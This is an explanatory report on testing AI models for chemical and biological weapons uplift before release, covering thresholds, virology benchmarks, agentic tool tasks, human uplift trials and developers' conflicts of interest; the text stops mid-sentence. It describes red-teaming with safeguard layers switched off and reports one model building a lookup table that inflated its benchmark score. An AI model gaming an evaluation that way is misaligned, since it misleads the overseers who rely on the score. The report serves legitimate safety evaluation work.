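# Testing AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse before release, and the problem of companies assessing themselves

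## What CBRN risk assessment before release is, and who does it

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and the term covers weapons of these kinds and their misuse. In a CBRN risk assessment, a developer tries to find out, before releasing an AI model, whether the model could help someone make or use such a weapon. The developer uses the assessment to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access.

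The concern is mass casualties. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces a path from a capable model, through the release of a harmful agent, to mass injury and death, and notes that the same biological ability can serve medical research. Developers therefore can't simply treat a model's knowledge of biology as a defect to remove. Scientists also disagree about how large the danger is, as David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). He added that policymakers and scientists were unprepared for the threat.

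The quantity that assessors most want to know is uplift: how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever the comparison group may use, for instance internet search alone, or the AI models already on the market. This choice matters a good deal. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's score on some task by five points over the model before it. After four releases the attacker is twenty points better off, yet a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor never sees a gain above five. Fixing the baseline at a past year avoids this, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that a fixed year may prove too rigid as the world changes, and treats the right baseline as an open question. (The Forum is an industry body, and its members are large AI developers.)

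Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required precautions. The level that triggers stronger precautions is called a capability threshold. Though the wording differs, the Frontier Model Forum finds that all six frameworks share a core threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. There is no agreed definition of "significantly", so each developer has to judge. Biology is the main focus of this work generally, and Anthropic has said that every safety framework from a leading AI laboratory makes some reference to biological risk. Developers publish their test results in a report that accompanies a model's release, called a system card or, by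 some developers, a model card.

### Where a model could help an attacker

An attacker has to choose an agent, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent in a usable form, deliver it, and avoid detection throughout. The Frontier Model Forum divides biological attacks into similar steps, with separate ones for designing a weapon and amplifying the attack's effects.

A language model mostly supplies information, but these steps require more than that. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) notes that an attacker also needs controlled goods and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing rules make hard to get. In an interview that RAND published in October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, described technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole pathway. A model could make planning far easier without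 making acquisition any easier.

Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of four of them and a 1% chance of completing the fifth. The attack then has a 1 in 1,600 chance of success. A model that makes two of the easier steps certain raises that to 1 in 400. A model that raises only the hard step to 50% makes it 1 in 32, a fiftyfold increase. Real steps are not independent, and this calculation ignores how many people try, which a helpful model might also change. Still, it shows why assessors look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers, and why a high score on general biology questions is weak evidence by itself of how much a model would help an attacker.

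The risk also depends on who the attacker is. A novice, someone with little training in the relevant science, might use a model as a tutor and reach basic competence with methods that specialists already know, which would increase the number of possible attackers. An expert already has that competence, so the worry is that the model helps with something new, such as a novel agent, or speeds up work that would otherwise take a team years. That could make the worst attack worse. Chin uses the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States as a historical parallel. The man investigators blamed for them already had skills and sophisticated equipment that most people lack.

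Until recently, assessments mostly concerned whether a model could help novices, the only case on which the Frontier Model Forum reported full consensus as of May 2025. For some models, the focus has since shifted to experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside critique of one of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessments, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The remaining question was whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate their work. This concern may not be purely hypothetical. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* says that in September 2026 the company reported blocking scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological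 weapons development. That is the company's own account, and it concerns people who already had training.

### The order of an assessment

Most assessments follow roughly the same order. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, is a recent case with unusually clear dates.

The developer's staff, usually with specialists under contract, write a **threat scenario** that describes who the attacker is, what resources that person has and which steps the model might make easier. When Anthropic did this in 2023, it asked its biosecurity experts what information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, how accurate the model's answers would have to be, and how often it would have to give good ones (*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, 2023). One alarming answer is rarely enough, because an attacker generally needs many correct pieces of information in a row.

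The developer normally chooses the tests, and cost strongly influences the choice. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, describes three levels of testing. The cheapest compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough, which takes days. If the new model scores higher and may be near a threshold, assessors test it directly on the bottlenecks in an attack, such as whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory problems as well as a trained virologist. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most realistic tests simulate a long stretch of the attack with harmless substitutes, giving some participants the model and others only ordinary resources. The Forum doubts that these trials are feasible for every model because they are so expensive.

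OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 leaned towards research ability, which makes sense if the concern is now misuse by experts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of an internal test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The system card also included an exploratory test in which an outside firm, Sequitur Research, examined how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone.

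Assessors often test a helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who gets past it. They also try to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, a process called elicitation.

Several organisations can share this step without making it independent. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. The firms SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. This still counts as internal testing because Anthropic ran the trial,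 whereas in external testing an outside body controls its own methods and conclusions.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator that specialises in biosecurity, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. Its main finding was that an early variant with the external filters switched off rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding revealed a weak inner layer of protection rather than a gap the public could exploit. Even so, it is a fairly good argument for testing the layers separately, while the developer can still make changes.

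**Interpretation.** Assessors then turn the scores into a statement about risk. They usually aim to rule out a threshold, which means concluding from the evidence that the model does not reach it. If novices with the model perform well below experts on a key task, assessors can take this as evidence that the task is still a bottleneck. But they may have picked the wrong bottleneck, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no consensus method for estimating the probability of real harm from even a realistic simulation. Nobody can run the decisive experiment either, because, as Guerra said in The Irish Times, testing biology from end to end would mean letting someone build a weapon. The developer's assessment team generally interprets the results, sometimes with internal reviewers who challenge its methods or with outside experts on contract.

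Senior people at the developer decide whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may separate these decision-makers from the assessors, so that technical staff can judge the evidence without direct pressure from the product schedule. It also expects the decision-makers to balance "competing organizational priorities" and to accept formal responsibility for the risk that remains. An outside evaluator's report is one input. SecureBio, for example, could report a problem to OpenAI, but OpenAI still decided whether to release.

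**Publication.** The developer writes the system card, and an outside evaluator may publish separately. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues for detailed reporting because published results provide evidence for a developer's safety claims and let other researchers examine the methods, which matters more when testing before release is done under severe time pressure. But this scrutiny can do less for a model that has already been released. For example, SecureBio published its summary of its GPT-6.2 work on December 2, fifteen days after the release.

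### From 2023 to 2026

Much of this routine is only a few years old. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, and it eventually engaged more than 50 across many subjects. Some tried to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and it relied largely on the experts' impressions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) called the resulting system card "unusually explicit". OpenAI cautioned that the team had assessed what the model could do, not how likely anyone was to use it for a weapon.

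In July 2023, Anthropic described more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts, who also helped turn their judgements into repeatable tests. That month, developers committed at the White House to internal and external security testing for risks including biosecurity. Safety frameworks then gave such tests a formal role. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment if it could not meet the safety requirements for a given level of capability.

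Public testing then grew quickly. A Frontier Model Forum list, which the Forum describes as incomplete, has three public documents on biological evaluations from 2023 and fifteen from 2024. One of the 2024 documents covers a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 by the American and British government institutes for AI safety. In the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold. It released the model under stronger safeguards for that reason, although it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

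But the practice was far from universal. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counted at least ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

By 2026 governments were more regularly involved. *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026) reports that leading American companies agreed to submit models to a task force under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, before releasing them. The tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, though the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what would follow from a bad result. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports that the British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. SecureBio now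 follows a set of published principles in every assessment.

### The developer's two roles

The developer has remained central to these assessments because it has the unreleased versions of the model, the training records and the staff who best know how to elicit the model's abilities. But it also gains revenue and an advantage over rivals by releasing the model, and a finding of danger can mean delay or costly restrictions. This conflict of interest doesn't show that any particular assessment is wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to want more than the developer's word.

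Separating assessors from decision-makers helps with pressure inside the company, but both groups still work for the same employer. In 2023, Anthropic argued for new, impartial third parties to conduct national security evaluations. Three years later, the reviewers of its Mythos 5.1 assessment still encouraged it to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments. Outside assessors depend on the developer for access. SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards only because OpenAI gave it a version that the public never received.

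## Knowledge tests and computer-based tasks

In the simplest automated tests of biological risk, the model answers written questions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the evaluations developers had reported by mid-2025. Question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Evaluators have since added harder tests in which the model carries out tasks on a computer, such as writing code or running a protein-design program.

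### How a knowledge test is built

Developers widely cite the Virology Capabilities Test, and Ho and Berg, who are generally sceptical of such tests, consider it more informative than the other common ones. It comes from SecureBio, the outside evaluator that later tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, 322 in the original version, many of them with images. The questions cover practical laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment has failed, and are meant to exclude anything a person could simply look up. SecureBio also left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material, so the test measures skills close to the dangerous ones, and assessors have to infer from the results whether a model has the dangerous skills themselves.

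Each question offers a list of statements (four to ten in the current version). The model gets one point if it selects every true statement and no false one, and nothing otherwise. Its accuracy is its average score over all questions. If every question had six independent statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225), while someone at 90% per statement would get 53%. A modest improvement in judgement can therefore produce a large jump in the score.

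A score like this means little without a human comparison. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. Evaluators run the model through the whole test several times because its answers vary. In April 2026, SecureBio ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported an average of 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. The model outscored every expert who had taken the test. But experts often answer only some of the questions, so their scores are less precise than the model's.

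World-Class Bio, also from SecureBio, has 96 questions on topics that only a handful of specialists know well, and the model answers in its own words. A grader checks each answer against a rubric, which lists what a correct answer must contain and which errors it must avoid. Some testers use other language models as graders, which is quick but can introduce the graders' own mistakes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a jury of three models that decides by majority. All three, one of them in a lower-precision version, were also among the 13 models tested, so they sometimes graded their own answers.

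### Why published scores differ

Reflection AI makes open-weight models, which anyone can download. In November 2026 it reported that its first, Beam, scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same score SecureBio had published for GPT-5.5. The two scores aren't comparable, so they don't show whether Beam knows as much virology as GPT-5.5. The test changed in July 2026 and now has 279 questions, and Reflection AI used only the 107 that don't need images. It also ran the test three times rather than ten. Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions, so both models clearly beat the people they were compared with.

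GPT-5.2 has two published scores, 56.4% and 52.5%, on the figure questions in *LABBench2*, a harder successor to an older biology test. The standard error is five points, so the difference could easily be chance.

Scores also depend on how the test is set up. One tester may give a model web search and a programming environment, while another gives it no tools. The model runs inside a harness, the software that passes it instructions and tools and collects its answers, and some models perform badly in an unfamiliar one. Testers must also decide whether to count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out of the average.

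Even one evaluator's figures can be hard to reconcile. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. But SecureBio's report on the pre-release GPT-5.5 gave 53.2%, so subtracting the published scores gives an improvement of about fifteen points instead of nine. A later version of GPT-5.5 or a different harness may explain why its two scores differ.

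With that caution, the table compares the two models on three tests, including the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory methods. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from runs without Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | average 22.1% | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | median below 33% | 56.2% | about 60% |
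| World-Class Bio | average below 14% | 53.2% | about 68% |

GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on all three. The largest gain was in rare specialist knowledge, which probably matters more for trained attackers than for novices.

SecureBio has a fourth test, on pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it. Reflection AI ran the July 2026 version on 13 open-weight models, which scored between 48.3% and 61%. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, so all 13 did. Anyone can download these models, and their developers can't withdraw them if a later test turns out badly.

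### Tests in which a model uses software

A model can answer isolated questions well and still fail at a job with many steps. ABC-Bench, another SecureBio test, therefore gives the model a goal, a programming environment and scientific software, and a program checks the output. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the model designs pieces of DNA for a standard assembly procedure, and another in which it writes the code for a laboratory robot to carry out that procedure. Models generally did worst on a further task, which concerns the screening of DNA orders.

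Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with doctorates or similar experience and at least two years of Python, and gave them up to five hours per task. The biologists averaged 33% on the DNA design and 20% on the robot code, while several models scored 90% or more on each. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool rather than write a program, and some of the experts lost points for coding mistakes.

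The robot task is also one of the few computer-based tasks whose scores have been checked against a real experiment. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a robot, and a human assistant passed error messages back to the model until each script ran. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to real equipment, though only for a routine procedure with a commercial kit and a person on hand. The newer GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on every ABC-Bench task but did not set a new high score on any of them, and it sometimes failed because of small errors such as a script's indentation.

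Other tests measure whether a language model can operate specialised biological AI tools, which predict or design molecules such as proteins. An attacker who couldn't run such a tool alone might get a model to do it. RAND tested whether models could handle the early stages, choosing a suitable tool and navigating its code. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) extends to later stages, with one planning task and eight execution tasks in the redesign of a viral protein, from finding a known structure to choosing the most promising designs.

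Of the 15 models tested, only Gemini 3 Pro completed every execution task perfectly at least once in ten tries. It always succeeded on four tasks, but its success rates on the other four were 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%. Multiplying the eight rates, which assumes that the steps are independent, gives a 2.7% chance of completing the whole process, or about one success in 37 attempts. This estimate is generous, because the testers had installed the tools in advance and supplied correct inputs at each step, so an early error couldn't affect later steps.

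Cai and colleagues also compared the models with 11 experts on three of the tasks. The experts averaged 55% on planning, against 88% for the two strongest models overall, but they did as well as any model at running the design tool. Seven models refused every task, and GPT-5.5 later refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about it from ABLE. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on the tasks it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning.

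A more recent concern is that a model might build a biological tool, not just use one. Some developers keep these tools private or train them without hazardous data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that leaving out data is not robust protection, because a capable coding agent can restore some of the missing ability by training the tool further.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild three tools from their published descriptions. The agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, training data and either the abstract or the full paper, but no internet access. Its score was its tool's performance on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original tool's. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% on a tool for designing protein sequences, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 90.5%. A score above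 100% means that the agent optimised harder for that measure, not that its tool was better overall.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.6% when reproducing the most complex of the three tools, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a tool to generate new ones. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found this by inspecting the output, since it wasn't apparent from the score alone. They don't count any attempt on this tool as a clear success. The failures are hard to interpret too, because the original training code also scored zero when they ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware. In SecureBio's pre-release testing, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and that figure should also be interpreted cautiously.

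A poor harness can produce the opposite error. In a smaller experiment on the protein-sequence tool, Kimi K3's score fell from 71.9% to zero when the researchers moved it to another harness, probably because it had trouble calling the tools. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed. An assessor who had seen only Kimi K3's second score might have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

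### How far the scores measure weapons risk

Ho and Berg point out that a low score on a relevant test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, at least if the testers made a serious effort at elicitation. It is unclear what a high score means, because an attacker needs more than knowledge, so the tests were most useful when models still failed them.

On most of the older public tests, models scored mostly below human experts in early 2023 and were approaching perfect scores by mid-2025. When scores are that close to the maximum, a test can't distinguish a somewhat more capable model from a much more capable one. Ho and Berg named the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception, and it still is in one sense, since recent scores of 50% to 56% leave plenty of room for improvement. But comparing a model with human experts is no longer very useful once it has outscored every expert who took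 the test.

Reflection AI's 13 models scored short of saturation, at 58.6% to 78.2%, on the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, an older set of public multiple-choice questions. Reflection AI took whichever answer letter the model rated most probable, without letting the model reason first. The lower scores may be due more to this method than to gaps in the models' knowledge of chemistry.

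Evaluators have responded with harder tests, but models can quickly reach top scores on these too. Liu and colleagues published ABC-Bench in June 2026. By November, Reflection AI had three open-weight models with perfect scores on the benchmark's DNA design task, and 11 of the 13 models solved every problem at least once in three tries. Some questions are still hard for models. GPT-5.2 scored only around 10% on one set of sequence questions in *LABBench2*.

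A high score may also reflect memory if test questions or their answers leaked into the model's training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues used another model to look for signs of recall in 72 attempts at rebuilding tools, and it flagged clear signs in 7 and suggestive signs in 17. Most of the flagged attempts involved the oldest and most widely copied tool. In ABLE, an open-weight OpenAI model got the best score on one research task while hardly using its search tools, and Cai and colleagues suspect that it was reproducing material from its training data.

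SecureBio keeps the questions in World-Class Bio and some of its other tests private (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). This makes accidental leakage less likely, but outsiders can't judge whether the questions are good. SecureBio also licenses its tests to developers, so privacy depends partly on how carefully they handle their copies. In a safety assessment, leakage makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer that wants to release a model quickly gains nothing from it.

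Ho and Berg's other main complaint was that developers disclosed so little about many of their own tests that outsiders had to take the results on trust. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, the internet-only group scored 25%, and one of Anthropic's thresholds was five times the baseline. That would require a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range. Some secrecy protects dangerous information, but publishing the range of a scoring scale would reveal little that is dangerous.

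Some of the facts behind this complaint have changed. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Mueller and Donoughe have since listed xAI among the developers that cite SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. Comparisons between companies were rare in 2025, except on the saturated public tests. SecureBio now compares models from several companies, and Reflection AI's report includes scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba models, which are available whether or not those companies publish their own. But developers' unpublished tests are still hard to compare.

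The gap between computer-based tasks and laboratory work has changed less. Sceptics argue that making a weapon depends on manual skill, which people acquire by practice, and on expensive facilities that are hard to obtain unnoticed. Knowledge tests measure neither. Software tasks get a little closer, but automatic grading is limited because, as *BioAgent Bench* (2026) explains, many biological answers need a laboratory experiment to confirm them, and several different analyses of the same data may be reasonable.

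Ho and Berg think the sceptics have a point but may overstate it. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other bottlenecks, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made the possibility plausible enough that Anthropic was largely right to add precautions for Claude Opus 4. Their conclusion still seems reasonable. Results have improved a good deal since, but Mueller and Donoughe, who help run the tests, wrote in February 2026 that what the scores mean for real-world risk "remains an open question". Better evidence would have to come from watching people attempt laboratory work with a model's help.

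## Experiments with human participants in biology

In a randomised uplift study, researchers recruit people, split them into groups at random and give every group the same task. One group can use only the internet, and another can also use an AI model. Volunteers differ in talent, patience and experience, but random assignment should spread these differences fairly evenly if the groups are large enough. Graders then score the results without knowing which group each person was in. The difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift.

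Researchers report this gap in different ways, which can make the same result sound more or less alarming. Suppose 5% of the internet group succeed and 17% of the group with a model. The gain is 12 percentage points, and the success rate is 3.4 times as high. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) are about 3.9 times as high, which sounds the most alarming of the three.

Participants' tasks vary even more. In some studies they write a plan, in others they work on biology problems on a computer, and in a few they work in a real laboratory. In the trials with models from 2025, the models helped novices a lot with the written and computer tasks, but much less with laboratory work.

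### Plans on paper

RAND ran one of the first planning studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It compared attack plans from teams that had a language model with plans from teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 the same year, with 50 biologists and 50 students, found small gains that weren't statistically significant either. These models are long out of date, but the practical difficulties of running such studies remain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists three that RAND identified: recruiting suitable people, making the task realistic, and having enough participants to detect an effect.

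By 2025 the results looked different. In the acquisition-planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which had groups of eight to ten people, the internet-only group scored 25%. Anthropic wrote that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and that their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The company then released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 standard. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed only this human uplift trial.

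A trial this small can reliably detect only a very large effect, and could easily miss a moderate one that is still worrying. With ten people in each group, the true averages have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the effect were that large, roughly nine in ten people with the model would beat the average person without it. With eight people in each group, the difference has to be about 1.5 standard deviations.

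A participant can copy a sound procedure from a model without being able to carry it out, and a grader cannot tell from the plan alone whether the participant has that ability.

### Biology on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems, including several of SecureBio's tests. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

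The study had two sets of participants. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed pattern rather than a random order. Each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and knew Python, did the longer coding and design tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models, usually for a single task.

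| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large effect. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

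The models often did better without the novices. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models working alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%, so people were either failing to get the best answers out of the models or overruling them. When a model can answer a question by itself, an uplift study mostly measures whether the person passes the answer on, so the results are probably closer to those of an ordinary knowledge test than one would expect from a study with human participants. Only ten people answered all the written questions, and although they gave many answers, they are a weak basis for conclusions about novices in general.

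The exception in the table is the long-form virology task, in which both groups received the main published paper on the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. The evidence is weak, because they accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help. But if they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the right source, and studies will measure less uplift whenever the comparison group already has that source.

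Zhang and colleagues also found that people with models wrote answers about 38 words longer on average, with more step-by-step lists. This hardly matters for a multiple-choice test, but in a planning study like Anthropic's, a grader might guess from the style who had a model, so the grading of written plans may not be fully blind.

### Work in a real laboratory

Laboratory trials avoid that problem, because assessors can't tell from a tube of cells who advised the person who grew them. But the trials are slow, expensive and hard to run safely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done such work. The task was a routine three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five people had OpenAI's o1 and the internet,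 and five had only the internet.

Three of the five participants with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with o1 had finished. The total for the internet group is unclear, because Romero-Severson and colleagues report one further success, which makes two, but give the total as three of five. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates overstate what they could have done alone.

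The pilot's observations are more useful than its counts. In early runs, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Using o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that people and circumstances vary too much for researchers to aim for statistical significance in such studies, and that they should instead record in detail where a model helps and where it doesn't.

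Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) attempted both in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their trial, the largest public one of its kind, ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants.

The researchers recruited adults around Boston and paid them by the hour. Nobody could have more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were not representative of the public. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment.

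**Resources.** The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. They could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the model group could use the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. In exit surveys, four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools, but excluding these four people didn't change the conclusions.

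Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept the tasks separate and used only non-pathogenic materials. Participants received goals without instructions and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

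**Grading.** Two coordinators collected samples under coded names and mixed the groups' samples together before assessment. The assessors and analysts didn't know who was in which group, and they relied mostly on instruments rather than opinion. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended but before learning who was in which group, so it couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either side.

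Only four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The model group had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons, so this result is suggestive at best.

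Because so few people completed the core tasks, the team later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind as a novice with only the internet (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, this estimate implies that about 28% could do it with a language model (interval 15% to 52%). The team hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

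They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group. But the steps aren't independent. Someone who never starts a task misses every later step in it, so a modest advantage at the beginning can carry through the whole sequence. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, which ran the trial, accordingly describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

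The participants' chat logs help explain why models that beat experts on virology questions helped novices so little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice such errors. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success in growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

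The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to join the steps together. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and could practise with the models at home, which participants weren't allowed to do.

The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A finding of little uplift suits the Forum's members. But the team registered its main measure in advance, used an independent statistician for the random assignment and published its analysis code, which makes the result hard to bias. Setting tasks too hard for almost everyone would also produce a null result, less obviously, but there is no sign that anyone intended this, since the researchers had expected far more people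 to succeed.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. On that assumption, about 75 people per group gave them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, but the actual rates were much lower than both the assumptions and the predictions.

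The chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, is its statistical power. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model doubles the success rate that the internet group actually achieved, from 6.6% to 13.2%. They want 80% power, and they use the conventional 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. A standard approximation for the number of people per group is:

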